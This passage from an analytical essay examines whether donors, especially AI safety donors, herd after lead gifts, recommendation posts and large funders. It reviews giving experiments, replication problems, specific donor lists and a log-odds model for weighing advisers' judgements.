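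The two results are compatible because an anonymous donor who adds 45 pence per person has shown no expertise, whereas many people know that the Gates Foundation employs specialists. Vesterlund's model also requires the second donor to know who made the first gift. A lead gift is therefore most likely to work as evidence of quality when the donor is known to be well informed and the charity is hard to judge.

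Other people's money can also replace private gifts. Government support for a charity works much like a large outside gift, and Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of its effects in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*. In experiments, each extra dollar of support reduced private donations by $0.64 on average. In surveys and historical records, private donations rose by $0.06. Donors outside experiments may know less about the support, or may take it as a good sign, but the rise could also occur because popular causes attract both kinds of money.

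### Which project gets the money

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, came closer to testing herding between recipients. They gave money to a random 100 of 200 new projects that had no backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The State University of New York, where van de Rijt worked, reported that 70% of the projects given money later attracted other backers, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects that received money were no better on average than the others, so the early gifts must have caused the difference.

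A second experiment varied the size of the early help. Doubling the money did not double the success, according to University College London's summary, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said that "it's the initial boost that matters", and that help has more effect on those who start with very little. In a cascade, too, the first few choices have a large effect and later ones add nothing.

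Kickstarter backers may have had other reasons for choosing projects with an early gift, however. Kickstarter charges backers only if a project reaches its goal, so money already raised makes a new pledge more likely to go through. A project with a backer may also be easier to notice. Many backers expect a product in return, which makes them partly customers. The published figures also don't show whether the extra money came from the 100 projects that got no early gift or from people who would otherwise have backed nothing. The experiment shows that a random early gift can attract more money to a project, but not that backers ignored anything they knew about the project.

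Outside an experiment, early support is rarely random. A good project may win its first backer on merit, and later backers who follow are then acting on real information about its quality. National Geographic, reporting on the study, accepted that small differences in quality might grow this way, but noted that nobody looks through all of Kickstarter before choosing.

The effect was much weaker for online petitions. The 2014 paper also tested early signatures on 200 petitions and found no significant effect. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of early signature counts. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more, but the effect was small. Petitions are a poor guide to how strongly donors with a fixed budget would follow others, because people can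 sign any number of petitions for free and have little reason to choose between them.

Changes in charity ratings generally did not affect donations to 90 charities in Washington State (Szper and Prakash, 2011). Yörük (2016) compared American charities that had just earned an extra star from the rating service Charity Navigator with charities that had just missed one. He found no clear effect overall, but an extra star raised donations to small charities by about 20%. Outside judgement thus seems to matter most when donors have little other information, as is the case for many AI safety donors. Ratings are based on published criteria, though, so donors who use them are relying on an assessment and not necessarily copying other donors.

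People may also converge on a cause without seeing anyone's gifts. Chapman, Dixon and colleagues surveyed 1,735 people from 117 countries and asked which causes their social groups usually support. Respondents described different patterns for men and women, older and younger people, conservatives and progressives, and religious and nonreligious people. These answers describe perceived support for causes, so they can't be used to predict which of two organizations with the same aim a donor will pick.

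### When donors converge in order to coordinate

*Focal points in multiple threshold public goods games* (Corazzini and Marini, 2022) pooled four experiments on how donors coordinate when several competing projects each need a minimum sum. The data contain 15,936 decisions, but they came from 1,328 people, who each made 12 decisions in fixed groups of four.

In every round, participants divide tokens between a private account and several projects. A token in the private account earns its owner two points. A token in a project earns every member of the group one point, plus a bonus, but only if the project reaches its threshold. Otherwise the tokens are lost. The threshold is usually 60% of the group's money, so the group can fund at most one project and nobody can fund it alone. If each person has 100 tokens, the threshold is 240, and the possible results include these:

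| What the four participants do | Points for each |
|---|---|
| All keep their tokens | 200 |
| All put 60 tokens into project A | 320 plus the bonus |
| Two put 60 into project A and two put 60 into project B | 80 |
| Three put 80 into project A and one keeps everything | 280 plus the bonus for the three; 440 plus the bonus for the fourth |

More choice can do damage, as the third row shows. All four people contribute as much as in the second row, but they fund nothing and end up worse off than if they had kept their tokens. Corazzini and Marini found that when there were more projects, participants contributed less, reached the threshold less often and earned less. Having a single project that was visibly better than the rest, because it paid a larger bonus, helped most. Groups with such a project coordinated better without contributing more. In some sessions a computer recommended a project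 at random, but earlier work suggested that this helps coordination only weakly.

Some groups could hand their tokens to one member to allocate. This made coordination less likely to fail only if the rules forced that member to pass a large enough share on to the projects. The benefit shrank when the member had fixed costs to cover. One of the four experiments also gave participants different amounts of money and different favourite projects. The researchers concluded that the richest contributors could impose their priorities on everyone else.

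The participants converged on a recipient, but not through an information cascade, because they all knew what each project would pay and nobody had private information to ignore. Converging also helped them, since a group that agreed on a project earned more. It would similarly help small donors deciding which new AI safety organization to bring up to its minimum budget. It would not help if each organization could make good use of any sum, because then no money would be wasted when donors chose different organizations.

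### How well the findings survive repetition

The average effects of social information look modest, even before adjusting for unreliable studies. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) combined 113 samples, totalling 100,469 people in 22 countries. The correlation between norms and giving was 0.18, so norms account for about 3% of the variation in giving. The correlation was stronger for norms about what people should do than for norms about what they actually do, and stronger when the norm came from friends and family.

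However, Chapman and colleagues found effects only in published research and in studies that were not preregistered. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to keep testing until a result is significant. An effect that disappears in preregistered and unpublished work may be mostly a product of selective reporting. Preregistered studies could also differ in other ways, such as using weaker messages, but the pattern is a strong reason to distrust the average.

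A July 2026 working paper, *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, supports the same conclusion. René Bekkers, one of the two researchers who ran the crowdfunding experiment, led the study. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that the team automatically checked papers about giving and found at least one statistical error in 46% of them. In 13% of the papers, an error changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of these errors favoured the paper's hypothesis.

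Fewer than 1% of publications on charitable giving repeat an earlier study, and about 60% of those repeats reached the original conclusion. When studies of messages like "most people give X" were repeated, the effects were much weaker or absent. Donors reliably responded to matching offers, and they gave more when their gift was likely to push a campaign over its target. The paper reporting these findings has not yet been peer reviewed, and with so few repeats, its conclusion about any one technique may depend on a handful of studies.

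Some reviews are more favourable. Saeri and colleagues combined 21 systematic reviews, covering 1,339 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.08 between fundraising techniques of all kinds and donations. They recommended making donations more visible, among other steps. Bekkers and his co-authors, however, found that public recognition does not reliably increase giving and sometimes reduces it. They also warned that meta-analyses of published studies tend to overstate effects, and this warning applies to many of the reviews Saeri and colleagues combined.

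This casts most doubt on the evidence about amounts, including the 17% increase in crowdfunding gifts. It casts less doubt on the evidence about seed money, because the repeated studies support at least one of the two explanations, which is that donors like to help a campaign reach its goal. The Kickstarter result is still the best direct evidence on how donors choose recipients, but the petition study that followed it tested signatures instead of money.

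### What carries over to donors who research their gifts

These percentages probably don't apply to AI safety donations. Most laboratory participants gave away a few pounds or dollars within minutes of earning them, and had no reason to study the charity. A person who sets aside $5,000 a year for AI safety has already decided how much to give and wants to know where to send it. Social information that makes people give 17% more could leave their choice of recipient unchanged.

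Lead donors are likely to matter more. Coefficient Giving employs specialists, and a small donor can learn more from seeing its name than from seeing an anonymous gift. The time needed for research is also worth a lot compared with a small donor's gift. In Vesterlund's model, the first donor investigates only if this costs less than about a fifth of her money. Someone with $5,000 to give could easily spend more than $1,000 worth of time on a single organization, so it may be sensible to rely on a funder that has already investigated it.

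But a large funder's grant may prove less than the first gift in Vesterlund's model, where the donor shows that she is informed by giving more than 40% of everything she has. A $100,000 grant is 0.01% of the budget of a funder that expects to give $1 billion in a year, so the funder could afford to make it as an experiment, with little investigation. The size of such a grant proves almost nothing, so small donors who take it as a firm endorsement are relying on the funder's reputation.

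Early support probably matters most for organizations without a track record. The Kickstarter projects had no backers yet, and the crowdfunding effect was largest at the start of a campaign. A first grant to an unknown researcher may therefore attract more new money than the same grant to an established institute, whether or not the first funder chose well.

It is harder to tell whether donors set aside what they know. The followers in the experiments by Potters and colleagues had no private information about the fund, so they could learn its value only from the leader's gift. Kickstarter backers may have had opinions about the projects, but nobody recorded those opinions before the early gifts arrived. To test this directly, researchers could ask donors to assess several organizations, show half the donors, chosen at random, where others had given, and count how many then moved their money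 against their own assessment. The urn experiments come closest to this test, and their participants tended to trust their own signals too much. Donors who have spent weeks on research may well do the same, while those who have read only a list of recommended organizations have little private information to trust.

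## Do AI safety donors follow recommendation posts and large funders?

Some AI safety donors say they follow others. One wrote that a post had led him to free up more money for giving. Another publicly recommended organizations based on other people's judgement and admitted this only when asked. These anecdotes show that influence exists but not how much money it moves, and there appear to be no public figures on that for AI safety. If a single cascade had swept the whole field, the people who advise donors would probably name much the same organizations in their posts, and on the whole they don't.

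### Who writes the posts

A writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety organizations every year from 2016 to 2021 and compared the job to GiveWell's. For the 2018 review, Larks read the year's papers on AI risk, weighed each organization's output against its budget and estimated how long its reserves would last. Larks accepted that this method favoured established organizations, and thought new ones should get their money from people who know them well. The method also gave little credit for outreach, which is harder to measure than papers. As far as Larks knew, donors had no other source for such a comparison.

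In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, decided to keep most of its findings secret, so Larks could no longer judge its work. One remedy Larks considered was for major donors to read the secret research and endorse it, so that small donors could rely on their judgment. Small donors would then have seen the major donors' choice but none of the reasons for it, as in the cascade model.

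Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published the longest of the recent lists. He has served four times as a recommender for SFF. In SFF's S-process, each recommender states how much they value giving further money to each applicant, and an algorithm turns these values into grants. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes organizations that he had mostly met as applicants in that year's round. For *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he combined his findings from two rounds and set a higher bar for new entries (Mowshowitz, 2025).

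Both lists sort organizations by his confidence in them. High confidence means he knows enough to be sure that an organization is at least a good pick, and even low confidence is a positive rating. He also estimates whether an organization needs less than $250,000, up to $2 million, or more to fill its budget. Bold type marks the safest choices for people who want to make a modest gift without looking further. A reader who gives to the names in bold is copying his choice, even though his reasons appear a few lines below.

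Mowshowitz says he had no time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He leaves out organizations he considers poor choices and doesn't say which they are, but others are missing because they asked to be left out, he had never heard of them, or he ran out of time. His top pick in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. He disclosed that he sits on the board of a group that used to house Lightcone, that LessWrong carries his writing, and that he has long known the people involved.

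The pressure on Mowshowitz's time has since grown. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that each recommender in SFF's latest round was officially allotted 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He exceeded the allowance, sometimes several times over, and already knew many of the applicants. A recommender's approval may therefore reflect years of acquaintance or a few minutes of reading, and outsiders can't tell which. In July he still planned a third edition of his list. On December 1, in *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he hadn't found the time, and instead offered his top picks and an account of Lightcone Commons.

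Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, posted a shorter list around the start of 2025, after serving as an SFF recommender. He argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds can suffer. He estimated that such groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the SFF round, and urged other donors to look for gaps there. He also pointed to SFF's list of organizations that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger, but warned that the recommenders had thought less carefully about that part. He presented his suggestions as worth considering, not as a blanket recommendation.

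The donor Michael Dickens publishes the reasoning behind his gifts. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, so he prefers advocacy to research. In 2024 he looked for a grantmaker to defer to, found none he trusted enough, and reviewed 28 organizations himself, largely from public information. He did the same for a smaller group in 2025, though he said he wasn't qualified to evaluate policy organizations.

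Dickens chose not to send his 2024 drafts to the organizations for checking. After he published, someone from MIRI pointed out that he had misunderstood its work with policymakers, and he added a correction. Another reader objected that people who read the first version of a post rarely come back for the corrected one. Donors may therefore keep relying on a mistake long after the author has corrected it.

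The blog Astral Codex Ten also covers AI safety giving, but in less detail. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post, argues that billionaires already fund most of the obvious causes, and that small donors matter more to political candidates and partisan groups that can't take some kinds of institutional money. The blogger adds that he has no good list of such candidates and groups.

### How much the lists agree

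Todd suggested 15 organizations and funds, counting the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm separately. Dickens named five top candidates in 2024 and five more that he would fund if he had more money. Of the 24 different names, only Lightcone was on both lists.

None of Dickens's five top candidates was among Todd's suggestions. Dickens's five were MIRI; PauseAI US, a protest group; the Center for AI Policy; the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests how the public responds to messages about AI risk; and Palisade Research, which demonstrates what AI systems can do as attackers. Dickens had also reviewed at least six of Todd's suggestions. He thought the Center for AI Safety was good but not short of money. With much more to give, he would have funded Manifund, though perhaps after charities in other fields, and he might have funded the Simon Institute, a governance group, and METR,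 which tests the abilities of AI models. He would not have funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

The next table adds Mowshowitz's lists and shows five organizations that he recommended and Dickens reviewed. The last column shows how many of the three authors favoured each organization, counting Dickens if it was among his ten choices.

| Organization | Mowshowitz, 2024 and 2025 | Todd, turn of 2025 | Dickens, 2024 | In favour |
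|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | High confidence; top pick in 2025 | Suggested | Would fund with more money | 3 |
| Center for AI Safety | Listed in 2024; could use over $2M | Suggested | Good, but not short of money | 2 |
| Palisade Research | High confidence in 2024 | Not suggested | Top candidate | 2 |
| AI Policy Institute | High confidence in 2024 | Not suggested | Would fund with a lot more money, but perhaps other causes first | 1 |
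| CEEALAR | Listed in both years | Not suggested | Would fund with a lot more money, but perhaps other causes first | 1 |

Mowshowitz's and Dickens's most recent first choices also differ. Mowshowitz would send a dollar to Lightcone, while Dickens in 2025 preferred PauseAI US, followed by a group that included MIRI and Palisade. Dickens's tentative favourite among organizations to which gifts are not tax-deductible was ControlAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

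This much disagreement makes a single cascade among the authors unlikely. It is weaker evidence about their readers, because people who spend weeks writing about charities are the most likely to have their own views. Some of the disagreement also comes from different goals. Dickens would have rejected many research groups even if he had fully agreed with Todd's assessment of them.

The authors often share a source when they agree. Todd and Mowshowitz almost certainly served in the same SFF round, so they probably agree on Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety partly because they saw the same applications. Dickens is less closely connected to SFF, but he trusts it more than any other grantmaker, and in 2025 he took SFF's published wish for further donations as a sign that Palisade could use more money.

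The agreement on Palisade probably rests on more evidence. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied to Dickens's 2024 post that they had investigated the group for a recent grant and were glad to see it in his top five. Mowshowitz had also recommended it, partly because he trusted its leader and partly because his own conversations with people in national security had convinced him that officials need concrete demonstrations. Each had looked at the group's work, though they could all have misjudged the same demonstrations.

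Lightcone has had the most public support, but some of it came from people who added little information. In Astral Codex Ten's *open thread 359*, Scott Alexander listed Lightcone's appeal among fundraisers he had heard about, and he promoted another of its appeals in *Open Thread 413*. A donor who treated these notices as additional evaluations would overestimate the evidence for Lightcone. But many of Lightcone's potential donors use LessWrong or have attended events at Lighthaven, so they have private signals about its quality and less need to copy others.

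Lightcone is also a case where recommenders went against the largest funder. According to Mowshowitz, Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone in 2024 even though Open Philanthropy's own advisers had found it highly effective. In its appeal that year, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone cited a shifting funding landscape and asked the wider community for more help than it ever had. Donors who responded were not following the largest funder, though some may have been persuaded by a blogger.

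### What donors and grantees report

The clearest statement of influence is a comment under Todd's post, which argued that opportunities were unusually good at that moment. A reader said the post had convinced him to sell $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than he would otherwise have sold, so that he could donate quickly. His decision was about timing and the amount available, and he didn't say which organizations would receive the money. His comment therefore resembles the experiments in which social information changed how much people gave.

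Another exchange comes closer to a cascade. Somebody publicly listed organizations they were excited about, including CLTR. A prospective donor who had read two of CLTR's reports and thought little of them asked why. The recommender answered that they didn't know CLTR's work directly and that their enthusiasm was "deference-based". The same was mostly true of two other organizations on the list, but the recommender had chosen the rest on their own judgement.

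Until someone asked this question, all the names on the list looked like independent endorsements. A reader who counted each as a new opinion would have made the mistake that Eyster and Rabin modelled, in which people treat copied opinions as new evidence. The recommender may still have had good reason to defer to others. Someone else argued in a separate discussion that CLTR does its most valuable work in private, so the people the recommender trusted may have known something that isn't in CLTR's reports, although public readers couldn't check this.

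Deference can also lead people to share new information with those they defer to. One reader told Dickens that his 2024 ranking conflicted with their own "largely deference-based" beliefs. The reader still disagreed with many of his conclusions, but planned either to form more of their own view or to raise some of his points with the people they deferred to. In the simple cascade model, information can't travel back to earlier decision-makers.

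Grantees sometimes expect donors to look at what funders have done. In a comment on Dickens's post, a representative of the AI Safety and Governance Fund pointed out that the fund had received no money from SFF's main process, the S-process, and only a speculation grant, which is a faster award made outside it. The representative wrote that this should lower donors' opinion of the fund's work but raise their estimate of what an additional donation could achieve.

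SFF's feedback arrived later and was more favourable than the lack of a grant suggested. Two recommenders had assessed the fund positively, but the representative understood that they had valued it at less than it had already received through the speculation grant. A third thought the project might deserve some support but ranked others higher, and worried that its outreach could overwhelm the effective altruism movement with newcomers. A donor who read the lack of S-process money as a rejection would have been mostly wrong. Dickens had given the fund $10,000 anyway, because he expected it to test many messages cheaply.

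Other donors treat a large funder's grant as a reason for caution. Dickens wrote in 2024 that, as a rule of thumb, he didn't want to support anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he was about 80% confident that its judgement on AI policy was bad. A critic called this bizarre, arguing that a funder that is sometimes wrong isn't reliably wrong. Dickens replied that he saw such a grant as weak to moderate evidence that an organization followed a strategy he didn't believe in. He said this had hardly affected his decisions because he had looked at the organizations directly, and he had put Palisade, for example, in his top five. His reaction fits the earlier point that donors with different aims may see another person's gift as a reason not to give.

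Writers of recommendation posts also borrow from one another. In 2026, one writer urged donors to support lobbying groups instead of research charities. Their evidence included an adviser's estimate that gifts to political candidates do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. The writer said they had not verified this figure. They also relied on Todd's post for the claim that Good Ventures had stopped funding many conservative think tanks. Readers of both posts might mistake this repetition for independent confirmation.

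### Money that followed a recommendation

The best count of gifts after a recommendation comes from outside AI safety. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, records donors' stated reasons for donating. Yglesias (2026), in *How to be a good person while crushing our Substack enemies*, reports that nearly 2,000 donors have cited his newsletter, Slow Boring, and given a total of $1.24 million, or a little over $600 each. This makes the newsletter the largest single source of referrals in GiveDirectly's history.

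These figures show that one writer can move a substantial sum, but they are an imperfect measure of how much donors follow recommendations. They cover several years of campaigns in which other newsletters took part and readers could get bonus articles for donating. Some donors would have given to GiveDirectly anyway, and others may have read the newsletter's reasons and agreed with them. Still, an AI safety organization that asked its donors the same question would know far more than any outsider does now.

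Donations to Balsa Research, the policy group Mowshowitz founded, provide rougher evidence. He put Balsa first in both of his lists, with high confidence. According to the fundraising letter he reproduced in December 2026, Balsa usually receives about $100,000 a year in grants and donations, but it received $280,000 in 2025. Even if his readers supplied the whole increase, they added about $180,000. The letter doesn't break the total down by donor, and a single large grant could explain the increase. Balsa also works mainly on American shipping law, so its donors may have little in common with AI safety donors.

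SFF has tried to attract other donors' money more directly through matching pledges. In 2025 it offered to match donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million and donations to Palisade up to $900,000 until the end of the year. Dickens mentioned both offers and suggested that donors might be especially interested in organizations with a match.

A match can make donors converge even if they learn nothing from it. Suppose SFF adds one dollar for every dollar that others give to MIRI, so that a $1,000 gift brings MIRI $2,000. A donor who prefers an unmatched organization now has a reason to switch, unless she thinks a dollar does more than twice as much good there. She has not changed her opinion of either organization, so this isn't an information cascade. But the pledge also shows that SFF thought well enough of MIRI to offer it $1.3 million, and some donors may follow for that reason.

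A donor's gift brings MIRI the extra $1,000 only if SFF wouldn't have given that money anyway. Larks called matching schemes tied to a single charity somewhat dishonest, despite having funded at least one. The size of a pledge is the most SFF will pay and doesn't show how many donors responded. To estimate the match's effect on donations, an organization would have to compare the gifts it received during the offer with those received by similar organizations that had no match.

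### Telling a cascade from shared evidence

Evidence on timing would be the easiest to collect. Researchers could ask organizations listed in a post, and similar unlisted ones, for the dates and sizes of the small gifts they received in the weeks around it. If gifts rose by an average of $50,000 at listed organizations and $20,000 at unlisted ones, the post's effect would be about $30,000 per listed organization. The comparison is needed because most posts appear late in the year, when people donate more and charities run their own appeals. Some of the organizations missing from Mowshowitz's list could form part of the comparison group, since he says he would have included some of them if he had had more time.

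A jump in gifts after a recommendation post would show that the post influenced donors, but they might have either copied the author's choice or weighed the author's reasons and found them good. One way to tell is to compare organizations that received a long, checkable explanation with those that received only a name or a line. Donors who respond to evidence should give more to the organizations with explanations. If the others attract just as much money, donors are probably following the author's choice.

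A survey could also ask donors which organizations they favoured before reading the post, what they knew that its author didn't, and whether they gave against their earlier view. Only donors who gave against their earlier view behave like Cora in the cascade model, who gives despite an unfavourable signal. Donors with no earlier view are deferring, but they have no private signal to suppress. Donors may misremember their earlier views, so it would be better to survey them before the post appears and again after they donate.

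When a recommender changes a verdict without revealing new facts, donors' reactions can help show whether they were following the recommendation. In a cascade, even slight bad news should turn many donors away at once, while donors with their own evidence would have less reason to leave. A reversal after the recommender uncovers serious misconduct is a poor test, because well-informed donors would leave too.

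When an organization's need for money changes, later donations can show which donors read the reasons behind a recommendation. In 2024, Mowshowitz thought that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, could use between $250,000 and $2 million. A year later, Mowshowitz praised it even more highly but reported that it needed no money for the time being. Donors who read the newer entry would probably have given elsewhere, while those who remembered only the name might have kept giving to it.

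Another test is whether later recommendations contain anything new. Mowshowitz praised the AI Futures Project more highly after taking part in several more of its simulation exercises and seeing the reaction to its published scenario. Dickens raised his opinion of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization, in 2025 because he had previously given too little weight to its articles in international media. Both men were adding or reconsidering evidence, unlike the person who recommended CLTR out of deference. Someone could go through all the posts in order and calculate the share of endorsements that rest on a fact or judgement no earlier post contained. A fall in that share over time would be a warning sign of herding.

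The lack of a 2026 edition of the Big Nonprofits list creates a rough natural experiment. If the earlier lists moved a lot of money, the organizations on them should have a weaker giving season this year than comparable ones that were never listed. But Anthropic employees' money and Lightcone Commons arrived in the same year, and Mowshowitz still named some top picks, so only a large effect would be detectable.

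A randomized test would be more convincing, and the 2025 list already has a website where visitors can sort organizations by mission, confidence or funding needs. Its operators could show the organizations in random order, hide the confidence ratings from half the visitors, and count how many in each group donate to each organization. Any difference in where the two groups gave would come from the ratings, because both would see the same descriptions.

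Lightcone Commons may soon produce the most direct figures on how much larger donors defer to others. According to Mowshowitz, one of its first evaluators, funders there can choose organizations themselves or follow evaluators of their choice. Each evaluator earns 2% of the money given through them, so the platform must record how much money follows each one. If it published those sums, along with the choices funders favoured before seeing the evaluations, outsiders could measure how much donors defer and how often they set aside their own judgement.

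## The argument for deferring to better-informed donors

A donor who copies a better-informed funder may be making the most sensible choice open to her. Deference means acting on another's judgement in place of one's own, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. The adviser knows more than the donor.
2. The adviser wants what the donor wants.
3. The donor's own research would add little for what it costs.
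4. A gift that follows the advice still makes a difference.

The adviser may be a professional who speaks to the donor, a fund that chooses grantees for its contributors, the writer of a recommendation post, or a large funder whose grants the donor copies. A premise of the argument for deferring can hold for one of these advisers but not another.

### What advisers know

Professional grantmakers can work full time on a question that a donor considers for a few evenings a year. Longview Philanthropy (2025) points to their dedicated focus, time to gather information and ability to seek out projects. These advantages are real, although Longview runs funds managed by such grantmakers and so has an interest in donors deferring to them.

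Professional grantmakers also have access to private information. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026 by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, mentions hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and confidential information about what grantees achieved. Linch, who assessed applications for the LTFF, gives examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) of what a funder can learn that a donor who reads only a public appeal would not. One academic proposed a line of research that looked new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was common. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had never explained why. In a third case, another funder warned of serious doubts about the project leader's competence.

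Funders often can't publish such reasons because they received the information in confidence or publishing it would hurt the applicant. Rejected projects then keep looking for money from outsiders who don't know why they were rejected. This produces adverse selection, in which the options still open tend to be worse than average because informed funders have already taken the good ones.

Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* adds that the best charity can be at least ten times better than a typical one in the same area, so experts could do much better than a donor choosing casually. regrantorfan, an anonymous donor who has given away millions of dollars, made a similar case in 2026 and compared choosing one's own charities to picking stocks. The comparison is imperfect because an amateur who gives up picking stocks can buy the whole market, and AI safety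 has no equivalent. The tenfold difference also helps experts only if they can tell which organizations are best.

The main objection to this argument is that advisers are short of time too. SFF allotted its recommenders about nine minutes per application in its latest round. Mowshowitz told readers planning a large gift to assume that no organization on his 2025 list had received the attention it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving announced shorter investigations in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

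Even so, the professionals probably spend more time on each organization than a small donor would. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over about 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 to $50,000 an hour, so a $1 million grant would get 20 to 67 hours on average. A quick decision can also draw on what people already know. For example, the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

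A commenter who had served as a temporary SFF grantmaker told Coefficient's staff that SFF's recommenders look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. The commenter argued that either the recommenders choose well, in which case the work can't be very hard and Coefficient should be able to do more of it, or they choose badly and SFF should stop. A staff member replied that they had specific unfavourable information about some groups in SFF's latest round, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choice. This supports deferring to somebody who has the information, but it doesn't help a donor who copies SFF's list, because the list was made without that information.

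People also learn less from experience when results are hard to see. Regrantorfan argues that weak feedback is a reason to use professionals, because amateurs don't notice their mistakes. But professionals get the same weak feedback. They find out whether a grantee finished its project, and they learn much less about whether the project made AI safer. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to act on the view that technical safety research had become more valuable.

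An adviser therefore probably knows much more than a donor about an applicant's character, past performance and standing with other funders. The adviser's advantage is smaller on current finances. The same staff member wrote that Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee's need for money every few months, but a donor can often check a single grantee's need with one email.

### The claim of a two- to fivefold advantage

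Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) made the best-known numerical claim for taking its advice. Coefficient wrote that it could typically direct outside funders to opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Good Ventures is Coefficient's main source of money, and its marginal funding is the grant it would make with one more dollar.

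The claim compares Coefficient's recommendation with Good Ventures' next grant, not with what the donor would have picked alone, so it doesn't measure how much the advice improves a donor's choice. A donor who already favours an excellent organization might gain nothing from the advice, while one who was about to fund a useless project might gain far more than a factor of five.

Coefficient gave four reasons for the advantage, two of which depend more on who the donor is than on how well informed they are. Good Ventures declines to fund some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income from any single source. A European policy group, for instance, benefits from having recognizably European funders. The other two reasons were that new funders could correct Coefficient's blind spots and that the field was short of money.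 Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change as to AI safety and security.

When a grantee limits its dependence on Good Ventures, one outside dollar can allow it to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This resembles a match, but it doesn't automatically double the gift's value. Suppose a dollar does v times as much good at this grantee as in Good Ventures' next grant. The outside dollar is worth v. The extra Good Ventures dollar adds only v − 1, because it would have been worth 1 elsewhere, so it adds nothing if the grantee is no better than the next grant. The total is 2v − 1, which means the grantee would have to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the next grant to reach Coefficient's range of 2 to 5.

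Coefficient's article gives no calculation for the range, and the figure is more than a year old. Coefficient has roughly tripled its spending in this area since then, which may have made its next grant less effective and so raised the multiple. New funders may also have filled the gaps it had in mind, which would lower the multiple. The personal service is only for large donors, but smaller ones can use the published reasons, for example by asking an organization they trust whether it needs to diversify its funding.

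### How much weight one adviser deserves

A better-informed adviser can still be wrong, so a donor needs to know how much contrary evidence should change her mind. If the pieces of evidence are independent, she can weigh them using log-odds. A source that is right with probability p has a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, p/(1 − p). She adds up the weights on each side and goes with the side that has the larger total.

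Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, which gives her opinion a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The donor can also take several independent looks at the organization, such as reading a paper, calling a former colleague and checking whether an earlier project met its goals. Each look is right 65% of the time and has a weight of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If two looks both contradict the adviser, their combined weight of 1.24 is still less than hers, and the probability that she is right is 54%. If three looks all contradict her, their combined weight is 1.86, and that probability drops to 38%.

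| Adviser is right | Adviser's weight | Contrary 65% looks needed to override her |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5 |

The donor's own assessments of the evidence must be independent of the adviser's view as well as of each other. If the adviser formed her view by reading a paper, the donor's reading of the same paper adds little.

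These numbers are also based on even odds that an organization deserves funding. If only one in four does, a favourable recommendation from the 80% adviser raises the probability to 57%, and a single unfavourable look by the donor then lowers it to 42%. A donor who thinks most appeals are weak should therefore be quicker to overrule a favourable recommendation than an unfavourable one.

A donor can't look up how often an AI safety adviser is right, but to weigh a single recommendation she only needs her best guess. If she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be right 65% or 95% of the time, she should weigh the recommendation as if the adviser were right 80% of the time. The uncertainty does more harm when she follows the same adviser for years, because the quality of all those gifts depends on which figure is true.

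### When several recommenders agree

Five recommenders who name the same organization seem to settle the matter, but their agreement is worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n recommenders estimates an organization's value, all are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones). The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

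n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With five recommenders and ρ = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. No number of further recommenders could raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The next table applies this to recommenders who are each right 70% of the time. The last column is the weight of one recommender multiplied by the effective number. This is an approximation when recommenders give only a yes or a no.

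| Correlation of errors | Five recommenders count as | Probability they are right if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72% |

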